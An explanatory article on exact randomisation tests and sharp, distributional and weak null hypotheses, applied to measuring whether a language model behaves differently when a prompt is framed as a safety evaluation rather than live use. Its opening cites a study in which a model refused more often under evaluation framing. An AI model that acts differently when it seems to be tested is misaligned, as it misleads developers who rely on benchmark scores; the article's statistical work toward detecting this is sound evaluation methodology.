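# Exact randomisation tests for comparing a language model's behaviour under two prompt framings, and when the sharp null holds

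## Fisher's randomisation test and the sharp null

A randomisation test is a statistical test for experiments in which chance decides which units receive which treatment. Ronald Fisher described it in *The Design of Experiments* (1935). The test yields a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Most tests calculate this probability from a model of how data vary, or from an approximation that improves as the sample grows. Fisher's test uses the probabilities with which the treatments were assigned. The experimenter knows these probabilities, so the p-value is valid at any sample size. However, the null hypothesis must be strict enough to determine how each unit would have responded to the treatment it did not get.

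Safety benchmarks score a language model's replies to test prompts, and developers use the scores as a guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. The scores can mislead them if the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. To check for this, evaluators often hold the *request* (the task or question itself) fixed and vary the *framing*, the part of the prompt around it. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) gave several models twenty requests, each with an opening clause that presented it as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, or, in the neutral framing, as a standalone request. OLMo-3-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, refused 59.3% of the time under the evaluation framing, 55.0% under the live framing and 47.5% under the neutral one. The gap between evaluation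 and neutral had a p-value of 0.007. The gap between evaluation and live use, which matters most for interpreting a benchmark, had a p-value of 0.141. Because regression standard errors are unreliable with only twenty requests, Burnat and Davidson demoted their planned regression to a robustness check and relied on a rank-based test of the per-request differences. Exact tests are most useful for samples of this size.

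### Potential outcomes and imputation

A *run* is one call to the model and gives one response. A *slot* is a planned run to which the evaluator has not yet assigned a framing, and slots are the units of the experiment. Each slot has two *potential outcomes*: the response it would give under the test label and the response it would give under the live label. The evaluator sees only one of them. Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in 1923 for field trials in agriculture, where a plot of land can grow only one variety of a crop in a season. Fisher's test treats both outcomes as fixed in advance. This assumption needs more defence for a language model than for a plot of land, because the model samples its words at random.

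The *assignment mechanism* is the random procedure that assigns framings to slots, together with the probability of each possible assignment. Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *What is a randomization test?*, require that the experimenter know those probabilities and that the draw be independent of the potential outcomes. A fair coin meets both requirements. A *test statistic* is any number the evaluator computes from the assignment and the responses, such as the count of refusals under the test label minus the count under the live label.

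A null hypothesis is *sharp* if it and the observed outcomes together determine all the unobserved ones. The usual sharp null is that the framing changes nothing: Yᵢ(test) = Yᵢ(live) for every slot i. Another is that the test label makes every response exactly fifty words longer. The unobserved length is then the observed length minus fifty for a slot that carried the test label, and plus fifty for a slot that carried the live label. Branson and Bind (2017), in *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies*, build confidence intervals by testing a range of such constant effects and keeping those not rejected.

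The *weak null* is the claim that the framing makes no difference on average. It is not sharp, because it allows the test label to cause some refusals and prevent equally many others, without specifying which. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) contrasts a weak null, which constrains only the averages of the potential outcomes, with a sharp null, which constrains each one.

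An outcome is *imputable* if the null and the observed data together determine it. Zhang and Zhao formalise this by comparing the assignment z that occurred with an assignment z* that could have occurred, and listing the slots whose outcomes under z* can be imputed from the data collected under z. The null is fully sharp if the list always contains every slot, and *partially sharp* if it sometimes leaves slots out. The test may be impossible to compute under a partially sharp null, because the statistic under z* can depend on responses that were neither observed nor imputable.

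Imputation also requires that a slot's response not depend on the labels of other slots. Zhang and Zhao count this condition as part of the null, so a small p-value could in principle reflect leakage between runs. Panossian (2026) tested prompt layouts in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* and guarded against leakage by sending every request as an independent call with no shared conversation or memory. Each layout's template was also byte-identical throughout, so each layout was a single treatment. The collected data cannot confirm either condition, so both remain assumptions.

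### The procedure

With these pieces the test runs as follows.

1. Assume the sharp null.
2. Fill in the missing outcomes. If the null is that the framing changes nothing, each slot's unseen response is a copy of the response it gave.
3. Redraw the assignment, using the mechanism that produced the real one.
4. Recompute the statistic from the new assignment and the filled-in outcomes.
5. Do this for every possible assignment, and add up the probabilities of those whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The sum is the one-sided p-value. For the two-sided p-value, compare absolute values.

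When all assignments are equally likely, the last step is counting. When they are not, as with a biased coin, each assignment is weighted by its probability. In both cases, the redraws must follow the design. Flipping a coin within each of twelve pairs of slots can produce 4,096 assignments, whereas choosing any twelve of the twenty-four slots can produce 2,704,156. An evaluator who flips coins within pairs and then shuffles all twenty-four labels freely is therefore comparing the result mostly with assignments that the design could not have produced.

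The logic resembles a proof by contradiction, except that the observed result is improbable under the sharp null rather than impossible. Donald Rubin called the test a "stochastic proof by contradiction", and Ding (2014) repeats the phrase in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*.

### Twelve requests, each sent twice

Suppose an evaluator sends each of twelve requests twice, with one copy labelled as a test and the other as live use. For each request, a fair coin flip decides which copy gets which label. A fixed rule classifies each response as a refusal or not.

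In four of the twelve pairs, the model refuses both times or neither time. The other eight are *discordant pairs*, in which it refuses once. It refuses only under the test label in seven of these and only under the live label in one. The first four pairs add nothing to the difference in refusals, so the statistic is 7 − 1 = 6.

Suppose the label changes nothing, so each slot would give the same response under either label. A pair whose responses agree then contributes zero to the statistic however its coin lands. Each of the eight discordant pairs contributes +1 if the slot that refused carries the test label and −1 if it carries the live label. If K pairs contribute +1, the statistic is K − (8 − K) = 2K − 8. The observed K is 7. The coins for the discordant pairs can land in 256 ways and those for the other four pairs in 16, which makes 256 × 16 = 4,096 assignments.

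| K | Statistic | Ways for the 8 coins that matter | Assignments of all 12 coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 1 | 16 |
| 1 | −6 | 8 | 128 |
| 2 | −4 | 28 | 448 |
| 3 | −2 | 56 | 896 |
| 4 | 0 | 70 | 1,120 |
| 5 | 2 | 56 | 896 |
| 6 | 4 | 28 | 448 |
| 7 | 6 | 8 | 128 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 16 |

The statistic is 6 or more in 128 + 16 = 144 of the 4,096 assignments, so the one-sided p-value is 144/4,096 = 9/256, or 0.035. It is 6 or more, or −6 or less, in 288 assignments, so the two-sided p-value is 18/256, or 0.070.

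The enumeration is unnecessary because the pairs that agree cancel out. The one-sided p-value is the chance of at least seven heads in eight flips of a fair coin. This is the exact version of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data that dates from 1947. Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*, note that the randomisation test and McNemar's exact test agree whenever a fair coin assigns the treatment within pairs and the statistic is the difference in means, and they prove that for yes-or-no outcomes the test is also valid under the weak null. The large-sample version of McNemar's test compares (7 − 1)²/8 = 4.5 with a chi-squared distribution and gives a two-sided p-value of 0.034, about half the exact two-sided value.

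At the 5% level, the one-sided test rejects the null here and the two-sided test does not, so the evaluator has to choose a direction before seeing the responses. Someone who tests whichever direction looks stronger after seeing them would reject a true null in 18 of 256 cases, or 7%, while reporting a 5% test. If no run affected another, a valid rejection supports the conclusion that at least one slot would have given a different outcome under the other label, but the p-value does not measure how many slots would have.

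The result also depends on how the evaluator scores responses. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) applied McNemar's test to framing effects in open models and found 21 of 140 comparisons significant when a language model judged the responses, but 1 of 140 when a heuristic rule scored them. An exact test accounts for chance in the assignment of labels but does not correct for a scoring rule that misclassifies refusals.

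Panossian carried out the same kind of enumeration on a real experiment, in which two OpenAI models turned verbal psychological theories into small programs, working from either connected prose or labelled instructions. Panossian used sixteen fair bits from a public randomness service run by NIST, the US standards agency, to assign the two formats within each pair of slots, and enumerated all 65,536 possible assignments in the analysis. Each slot contained ten calls, so the experiment made 320 calls, but its effective sample size was sixteen, the number of coin flips. Five informative pairs that all differed in the same direction would still have been enough for a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or 0.031. The data supported neither of Panossian's two registered hypotheses.

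### Why the p-value is exact

A test is *exact* if it rejects a true null with probability at most the stated level, at any sample size. Fisher's test is exact, and the proof is short.

Suppose the sharp null is true. Then the filled-in outcomes are the real ones, so the recomputed statistic t(z) is the value the experiment would have produced under assignment z. The filled-in table is the same whichever assignment occurs, so t is a fixed function. Let p(z) be the p-value the evaluator would report after assignment z. It is the probability that a fresh draw Z* from the assignment mechanism has t(Z*) ≥ t(z).

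Fix a level α and consider the assignments with p(z) ≤ α. If there are none, the test never rejects. Otherwise, let z₀ be one of these assignments with the smallest statistic. Whenever the test rejects, the actual assignment Z satisfies t(Z) ≥ t(z₀). Therefore

P(p(Z) ≤ α) ≤ P(t(Z) ≥ t(z₀)) = p(z₀) ≤ α.

The middle equality holds because Z and Z* come from the same mechanism. The argument relies on the sharp null, which makes t a fixed function that the evaluator can compute, and on the mechanism being the one the evaluator actually used. It requires no assumptions about the distribution of the responses and works for any statistic, although a poorly chosen statistic will miss real effects. Zhang and Zhao prove a more general theorem, in which the guarantee holds for the particular potential outcomes at hand, not just on average over imagined samples.

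The true error rate can fall below the stated level because only certain p-values are possible. In the twelve-request example, the one-sided p-value goes from 9/256 (0.035) to 37/256 (0.145) with nothing in between, so a nominal 5% test rejects a true null only 3.5% of the time. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025), in *Randomization Inference*, describe a version that reaches the stated level exactly by using an extra random draw to decide borderline cases. Here it would reject with probability 0.136 whenever K is 6. An evaluator who does not want the result to depend on an extra random draw can use the slightly conservative test instead.

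### Sampling the assignments

Forty pairs have about 1.1 trillion possible assignments, too many to list. The evaluator can instead draw m assignments at random from the mechanism and count the number b whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

The added ones stand for the assignment that occurred. Under the sharp null, that assignment and the m redraws are m + 1 independent draws from one mechanism, so the observed statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 values. The formula gives the share of these values that are at least as large as the observed one, itself included, and the probability that this share is α or less is at most α. This holds for any number of draws, as *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2025) also states. With 999 redraws in the twelve-request example, b would be about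 35 and p about 0.036.

Many analysts compute b/m instead. It is an unbiased estimate of the full p-value, but Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that it rejects too often. For a continuous statistic, 20 redraws and a nominal level of 5%, the true error rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 redraws it is 5.1%, which hardly matters for one test but matters a good deal for many, because b/m can be zero and a p-value of zero survives any correction for multiple testing. In their genetics example, 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes would yield around 30 zeros even if no gene had any effect. An evaluator who crosses dozens of models with several framings and several ways of scoring a response faces a milder form of the same problem.

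### Fisher's hypothesis and Rubin's name for it

Fisher's best-known example was a tea tasting. As Ritzwoller and colleagues retell it, a colleague of Fisher's claimed she could tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four each way, and presented them in random order. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so a perfect score has a p-value of 1/70. The null hypothesis was that she could not tell the difference, which in terms of potential outcomes means that her verdict on each cup would have been the same had Fisher poured it the other way.

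*A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment* (2015) says that Fisher never explicitly used potential outcomes, and that later authors, including Welch, Rubin and Cox, suggested he had tacitly relied on the hypothesis of no effect on any unit. Basu's 1980 article *Randomization Analysis of Experimental Data* traced the test to Fisher's brief remarks on an experiment of Darwin's and concluded that the test was not logically viable. Rubin wrote a comment on that article, and Ding credits Rubin's work of that year with the first use of the name "sharp null". Fisher's and Rubin's statements of the null both lead to 1/70 for the tea tasting, but Rubin's is more useful for a language model because it specifies what would have to be true of every run.

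The same calculation can be used when nothing was assigned at random. Zhang and Zhao call this a *quasi-randomisation test*. It assumes that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses a test of this type. The auditor draws several outputs from an original prompt and several from an altered one, pools them and shuffles the labels, assuming that the pooled outputs are exchangeable if both prompts have the same distribution of outputs.

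## What the null says about a model whose output is random

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request the first time and answer it the second, even under the same framing. This makes it unclear what "the response this run would have given under the other framing" refers to. Fisher's test treats that response as fixed in advance, but the test remains valid because its p-value is also exact under a hypothesis about the probability distribution of the responses, which makes no claim about any single run.

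### Requests, runs and slots

An evaluator can send the same request under both framings, whereas a vaccine trial reveals only one outcome per person. *Potential Outcomes*, a lecture for a Princeton course (Horta Ribeiro, 2026), uses separate indices for the problem, i, and the run, r. Its example compares a standard prompt for maths problems with one that asks the model to think step by step. Each pair (i, r) has two potential outcomes, Y⁰ᵢᵣ and Y¹ᵢᵣ, which record whether the model would solve problem i on run r under each prompt. The effect on one run, Y¹ᵢᵣ − Y⁰ᵢᵣ, cannot be observed. The effect on the problem is the average of this difference over all possible runs, and an evaluator can estimate it by repeating the problem under both prompts.

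When comparing framings, the request corresponds to the problem and the pair (i, r) is the slot. The slot is the unit because the coin flip assigns a framing to each slot, while each request receives both framings.

Even when the label has a large effect on refusal rates, a single pair of outputs can differ in the opposite direction. Suppose a model refuses a request 50% of the time under the test label and 30% of the time under the live label. If the evaluator sends the request once under each label, the model refuses only under the test label with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and only under the live label with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or in about one pair in seven.

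Counting the sampler's random numbers as part of the slot is one way to give the unobserved response a definite meaning. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and a sampler picks one. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) obtains the response to a different input by running the model again with the same random numbers. The sampler adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the same method to model the joint distribution of a text and its counterfactual, and *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) runs two Llama models of different sizes on shared random numbers. An evaluator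 could also run one model under two framings with the same random numbers.

Whether the sharp null holds for a model with random output depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into words. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.3 under either label, and let U be a random number between 0 and 1. One sampler refuses whenever U is below 0.3, whatever the label, so changing a slot's label would never change its outcome. Another refuses when U is below 0.3 under the live label and when U is above 0.7 under the test label. The refusal rate is still 0.3 under both labels, but changing the label would change the outcome in 60% of slots. With only one response per slot, the two samplers produce data with the same distribution, so an observer cannot tell them apart.

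### Three null hypotheses

An evaluator who reports "no effect of framing" could mean any of three things.

| Null hypothesis | What it requires | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Every slot would give the identical response under either framing | Differences between requests, and between runs of one request |
| Distributional | The joint distribution of all responses is the same however the labels fall | Single responses that would change with the label, as with the second sampler above |
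| Weak | The average outcome is the same under both framings | A refusal rate that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 on one request and falls from 0.6 to 0.2 on another |

The sharp null implies the distributional null, which implies the weak null if the average covers the sampler's randomness as well as the requests. In a given set of twelve slots, the second sampler could by chance produce more refusals under one label than under the other, even though the refusal rates are equal.

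In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) write a model's outcome as a random draw from a distribution F(· | W, X), where W is the treatment and X the other inputs. They hold the model, the prompt template and the sampling settings constant. If runs are independent, the distributional null is that F(· | test, X) = F(· | live, X) for every request X in the experiment. The version with a joint distribution is more general because it allows runs to be correlated, for example when a busy server affects several at once, but it does not allow a response to depend on the labels of other slots.

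### Why the test is exact under the distributional null

Let Z be the assignment of labels and Y the full list of observed responses. The evaluator draws Z by a known random mechanism that has no connection with anything else that affects the responses. Under the distributional null, the distribution of the responses is the same for every assignment:

P(Y = y | Z = z) = P(Y = y) for all y and z.

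This is the definition of independence, so Y and Z are independent.

Now consider only the cases in which the responses are some particular list y. Because of the independence, knowing y reveals nothing about Z, and each assignment still has the probability that the mechanism gave it. With y held constant, the statistic t(Z, y) is a fixed function of the assignment. The proof for the sharp null needed nothing more than this, so

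P(p(Z, y) ≤ α | Y = y) ≤ α.

The bound holds for every list y, and therefore also on average over all lists:

P(p(Z, Y) ≤ α) ≤ α.

The proof does not use any unobserved response. The evaluator still copies each slot's response into the empty cell when recalculating the statistic, but the copy need not match what the slot would have produced there. The Monte Carlo p-value also remains valid because, given Y, the real assignment and the redraws all come from the same mechanism.

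In the example with twelve requests, suppose request i has refusal probability pᵢ under both labels and runs are independent. The model then refuses only under the test label with probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and only under the live label with the same probability. A discordant pair is therefore a fair coin flip, whatever pᵢ is. The probability of seven or more heads in eight flips is still 9/256, and the evaluator doesn't have to assume that any run's response was predetermined.

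A rejection now supports the conclusion that, for at least one request, the framing changes how likely the various responses are. An evaluator usually wants to know about the model's tendencies in this sense, because the same run will never occur again. As before, leakage between runs would be another explanation for the rejection.

The test relies mainly on random assignment. Horta Ribeiro argues that giving each problem the same number of runs under both prompts is enough, because the run index "is just an arbitrary label". This is reasonable if the runs are interchangeable, but it fails if their order matters, for example because the provider updates the model halfway through.

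### Deterministic decoding

A setting called temperature controls how random the sampler is. It follows the model's probabilities at temperature one and always takes the most probable token at temperature zero, which is called greedy decoding. Persson and colleagues treat greedy decoding as a special case in which the distribution F puts all its probability on one response, so the outcome is a function of the treatment and the inputs.

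If the function is deterministic, an evaluator who sends a request under both framings observes both potential outcomes. Suppose the twelve-request results came from such a model, with seven requests refused only under the test label, one refused only under the live label and four unaffected. The sharp null is then false, and a single difference would have refuted it. The average effect on these twelve requests is (7 − 1)/12, a rise of 50 percentage points, with no sampling error. The copy with the test label gives the same response whichever way the coin lands, so the true statistic is 6 in all 4,096 assignments.

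Flipping the signs of the twelve differences at random still gives a p-value of 9/256, but for a different hypothesis. Let dᵢ be the outcome of request i under the test label minus its outcome under the live label. Sign-flipping is valid if the requests are independent draws from a wider population in which the effects are symmetric, meaning that d and −d have the same distribution. For a yes-or-no outcome, the effect can only be −1, 0 or 1, so symmetry means that the test label causes refusals as often as it prevents them, which is the same as an average effect of zero.

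For graded outcomes, symmetry requires more than an average effect of zero. Suppose the test label lowers the score by 1 on nine requests in ten and raises it by 9 on the tenth, so the average effect is zero. In a sample of ten requests, all ten effects will be −1 with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Sign-flipping then gives a two-sided p-value of 2/1,024, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that the label lowers scores on average.

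The argument also needs a random sample of requests, but evaluators more often write their requests or take them from a benchmark. Without a random sample, sign-flipping is a quasi-randomisation test. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses such a test to study models' internal workings, swapping the two sides of each matched pair with probability one half in 99 trials. Its interpretation of the result depends explicitly on the exchangeability of the pairs, and it treats a target with fewer than eight pairs as untestable. An evaluator who cares only about the twelve requests at hand has nothing left to test.

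Deterministic decoding can also exaggerate or hide an effect. Suppose one token decides whether the model refuses. If the test label raises the probability of refusal from 0.45 to 0.55, then under greedy decoding the model never refuses with the live label and always refuses with the test label, so an effect of 10 percentage points becomes one of 100. If the test label raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, greedy decoding shows no effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a similar warning from Miller. In Miller's simple true-or-false example, the expected score rises from 2/3 to 3/4 when the temperature drops from one to zero. An exact result at temperature zero may therefore not describe how the label affects a model that people use at a higher temperature.

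### Whether temperature zero is deterministic in practice

Many hosted models no longer offer temperature zero. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the speed of the code they write, requested it wherever a service accepted the parameter. Google's service ignored the request for gemini-3.8-flash, and DeepSeek's ignored it in the default thinking mode of deepseek-v4.1-flash. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted only the default temperature for their reasoning models. Only grok-4.6 and glm-5.3-flash generated code at temperature zero.

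Even where setting the temperature to zero works, responses can vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server processes simultaneous requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. A small difference can change which token is most probable, and the text diverges from there. The company asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to routines whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

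Other experiments found similar results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch, and the response in a batch of eight differed from token 58 onwards. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) repeated identical calls twenty times at temperature zero. Calls sent one at a time gave identical responses, but with other traffic on the server, four of twelve sets contained more than one distinct response. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* (2026) reports 4,104 experiments at temperature zero with fixed random-number seeds, in which hosted models reproduced their own outputs 22.1% of the time and local models 95.6%.

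Randomness in a model's output matters for a randomisation test only if it changes the scored outcome, and often it does. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested fourteen commercial deployments, each a model reached through a particular service. Each deployment received the same 70 prompts five times on each of two days, and each prompt asked whether a device's documents met a requirement. All fourteen returned differing text for at least one prompt, and twelve changed at least one label, such as "Satisfied". Eight deployments rejected temperature zero and four ignored it. The remaining two were the same model, claude-haiku-4-5, reached by two routes. Within one day it changed its label on 4 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's.

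Suzuki's employer sells a deterministic alternative, but a controlled comparison supports the batching explanation. When eight senders shared one server, a model running batch-independent routines gave identical outputs every time. Without those routines, its text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and its label varied on 5.

It is risky to treat one difference as a refutation of the sharp null, because the same prompt can produce different labels on different runs. Two runs differed with probability 0.034 for claude-haiku-4-5 through Anthropic's service and 0.137 for gpt-6-luna through Microsoft's. If an evaluator sent 70 such prompts twice each with the same framing, they would expect about 2 pairs with different labels from the first deployment and about 10 from the second. A few identical runs cannot establish determinism. As Suzuki notes, five identical runs exclude only a change probability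 above 45%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. An evaluator would need 59 identical runs to exclude a probability above 5% with the same confidence.

Fixing the seed at a higher temperature has the same problem. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities vary when a prompt shares a processor with others. The variation was considerable for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1, so batching can alter sampled responses as well as greedy ones. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports that when identical calls were resent with the same seed, none of four comparable pairs matched on a hosted model, while all 34 matched on a server that the researchers controlled. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a fix for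 people who run their own models with the SGLang software, which combines batch-independent routines with a seed for each request. The average slowdown is about 34%.

Variation from batching does not invalidate the randomisation test, as long as the load on the server does not depend on the labels. It is one more source of randomness, which the distributional null already allows for. An evaluator who cannot control the temperature or seed can still measure the variation by repeating identical requests. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a study of discrimination by AI agents, did this and found that its main model returned a different score on roughly two thirds of repeated identical calls.

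### Several runs under each framing

Suppose an evaluator sends each request six times, three times under each label. The evaluator can redraw the labels in two natural ways. The first is to choose any three of the six runs as the test runs, which gives 20 arrangements per request. The second is to keep each group of three together and either swap the two labels or leave them, which gives 2.

| | Relabelling runs | Swapping whole conditions |
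|---|---|---|
| Arrangements for one request | 20 | 2 |
| Arrangements for twelve requests | 20¹², about 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2¹² = 4,096 |
| Smallest one-sided p-value from one request | 1/20 | 1/2 |
| Null hypothesis | The framing does not change the distribution of responses to these requests | The framing's effects are symmetric around zero in a population of requests |

Relabelling the runs is a suitable way to test the distributional null. If a single request is run six times and a random draw decides which three runs carry the test label, there are 20 possible arrangements. All 20 are equally likely if the framing makes no difference, so three refusals under the test label and none under the live label would have a p-value of 1/20. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a study of cooperation between models in simple games, relabels runs in this way 10,000 times, holding the model, game and setting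 fixed.

Swapping whole conditions suits claims about requests in general. Under the null, the framing may change the responses to every request, provided the effects balance out across the population. As in the deterministic case, the requests must be a random sample from that population. More runs make each request's average more precise, but the number of arrangements depends only on the number of requests. Horta Ribeiro points out that repeated runs of one problem are not independent draws from the population of problems, and that a simple remedy is to average them before computing standard errors.

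The two methods can give very different results. Suppose the test label turns certain refusal into a certain answer for half the requests in a population and does the reverse for the other half, so the average effect is zero. An evaluator samples twelve requests, runs each three times under each label, and sees three refusals under one label and none under the other. Relabelling runs gives a two-sided p-value below 5% whenever eight or more of the twelve requests change in the same direction, which happens 39% of the time. Swapping whole conditions does so only when ten or more change in the same direction, which happens 3.9% of the time. The rejections from relabelling runs are correct for the distributional null, since the label affects every request. They would be false alarms if the evaluator reported that test labels make the model refuse more, or less, in general.

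If one coin flip assigns a label to a whole block of calls, as in Panossian's experiment with ten calls per slot, the evaluator has to swap whole blocks, even to test the distributional null, because the individual calls never had separate assignments.

### Testing whole responses

A count of refusals will miss a framing that changes only the content or tone of the answers. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar test the distributional null for the full text of responses to one prompt. They relabel the runs and use a statistic based on the meaning of the responses.

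1. Draw k responses to the original prompt and k to the altered one.
2. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Measure the similarity of two responses by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
3. Collect the similarities between pairs of original responses, which show how much the model varies anyway. Separately, collect the similarities between original and altered responses.
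4. Calculate how far apart these two sets of similarities are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. This is the test statistic.
5. Pool the 2k responses, pick k at random to stand in for the originals, and repeat steps 3 and 4. Do this B times.
6. Compute the Monte Carlo p-value from the real statistic and the B others.

The test shuffles responses rather than similarities because the similarities are not exchangeable. Each response contributes to many similarities, which makes them correlated. Independent responses from a single distribution are exchangeable, so the test does not require random assignment. It also needs no further calls to the model, which are usually the main expense.

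Rauba and colleagues tried the test on a healthcare question, adding an instruction to act in a particular role. They expected four medical roles to leave the responses much the same and four others, such as comedian and child, to change them. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 roughly fitted this pattern. No medical role produced a significant change in either model, while two of the other four did in GPT-4 and three did in GPT-3.5. Smaller models did not fit the pattern. For example, Gemma-2-9B's responses changed significantly under three medical roles and none of the others. With prompts of 800 or 900 tokens, no role had a detectable effect.

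The apparent stability under medical roles depended on the choice of statistic. When Rauba and colleagues replaced their usual embedding model with each of three alternatives, they found significant changes for all eight roles every time. In a separate comparison of distance measures, they found changes for two roles using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and for all eight using energy distance. Their figures for the medical roles are hard to reconcile with their description of the significance results as fairly consistent across measures. More plausibly, the medical roles did change the responses and the original statistic was too insensitive to show it. Each version of the test is valid on its own, but trying several and reporting the smallest p-value is not, so the evaluator needs to choose the embedding and the distance in advance.

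In a further experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked for advice on heart disease and compared prompt changes that should alter the recommendation, such as a different cholesterol level, with changes that should not, such as a different patient name. When they set the threshold so that 5% of the irrelevant changes counted as detections, the test detected at most 23% of the relevant ones in any of the eight models on their conference poster. Detections of irrelevant changes, which they call false positives, are not necessarily errors. A new name may alter the wording of the advice without altering the recommendation, in which case the distributional null is false and rejecting it is correct.

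## What randomly assigning the framing adds

Rauba and colleagues could shuffle responses without coin flips because independent responses from one distribution are exchangeable. In practice, an evaluator collects responses over minutes or months, from a service that many customers share and the provider can change. If conditions differ between runs under the two framings, the responses are not exchangeable, even when the framing has no effect. Assigning the framing to each slot with a fair coin flip solves this problem because every slot then has the same chance of either framing, however conditions differ between slots.

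### The same calculation with and without a coin

Zhang and Zhao compare two studies of paired units. In the first, an experimenter forms the pairs, then randomly chooses which unit in each pair gets which treatment. In the second, a researcher pairs units that have already had one treatment with similar units that had the other. An analyst can swap labels within pairs in both studies, and identical data give identical p-values. In the first study, the swaps produce assignments that the experimenter's random draw could have produced. In the second, they make sense only if the two units in a pair were equally likely to receive either treatment, and someone may later find a difference between them that the researcher overlooked.

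Ye and Zhao (2026) state this assumption in a lecture on randomisation inference. With n matched pairs, there are 2ⁿ ways to label one unit in each pair as treated, and the analyst assumes that each has probability 2⁻ⁿ. That is true if the units are independent draws from one population and are matched exactly on recorded characteristics. The test also requires that no unrecorded characteristic influence both the treatment and the outcome. In a randomised experiment, flipping a fair coin for each pair gives every labelling probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the analyst does not have to assume any of this.

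An evaluator who always sends the live version first is like the second researcher. The assignment that occurred had probability one, so swapping labels within pairs compares the result with schedules that the evaluator's script could never have produced.

Zhang and Zhao separate three kinds of randomness: nature's, in the potential outcomes; the experimenter's, in the assignment; and the analyst's, in the computation. For a language model, the first includes variation from the sampler, batching on the server and any change to the served model. The second is the random assignment of framings, and the third is the Monte Carlo redraws of that assignment. A randomisation test holds the first kind fixed and calculates its p-value from the other two, so the evaluator doesn't need a theory of how the service behaves from one minute to the next, as they would for a quasi-randomisation test.

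### A hospital trial analysed in seven ways

Zhang and Zhao show how much this can matter with data from a trial in Melbourne, Australia, in which hospitals stopped providing weekend allied health services, such as physiotherapy, and researchers measured how long patients stayed. Zhang and Zhao use six wards of one hospital. All six had the services in the first month, and one more ward lost them in each of the next six months. The researchers had drawn the order at random from the 6! = 720 possible orders.

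The null hypothesis is that removing the services changed no patient's length of stay. Zhang and Zhao tested it by permuting the order of the wards, the month each patient arrived, the ward each patient stayed in, and every combination of these, for seven tests in total. Only the order of the wards was random, so only the test that permutes that order alone is a randomisation test. They used three statistics, all based on the logarithm of length of stay. The table gives one-sided p-values for four of the seven tests.

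| What the analyst permutes | Difference in means | Adjusted for ward | Adjusted for ward and month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the wards (randomised) | 0.0833 | 0.0042 | 0.0069 |
| Month of admission | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Ward | 0.0000 | 0.0049 | 0.0000 |
| Order and month | 0.0029 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

For the simple difference in means, 60 of the 720 orders give a value at least as large as the observed one, so the randomisation test does not reject the null at the 5% level. All six quasi-randomisation tests reject it, five of them with a p-value of 0.0000.

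The difference in means is a poor statistic here because stays were getting longer throughout the trial and more wards lacked the services in the later months. Patients without the services would therefore have had longer stays even if the services made no difference. All 720 orders contain the same trend, so it affects the comparison values as well as the real one. Permuting the months removes the trend from the comparison values only, and treats the months as interchangeable, which is doubtful if some illnesses are seasonal. Permuting the wards treats them as interchangeable, although they have different specialties.

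The quasi-randomisation tests also give inconsistent estimates. Permuting wards gives a 90% confidence interval for the effect on log length of stay of 0.30 to 0.42 with the first statistic and 0.04 to 0.19 with the second. These intervals do not overlap, although they come from the same data and the same permutations. The randomisation test's intervals, −0.09 to 0.72 and 0.06 to 0.30, are consistent with each other.

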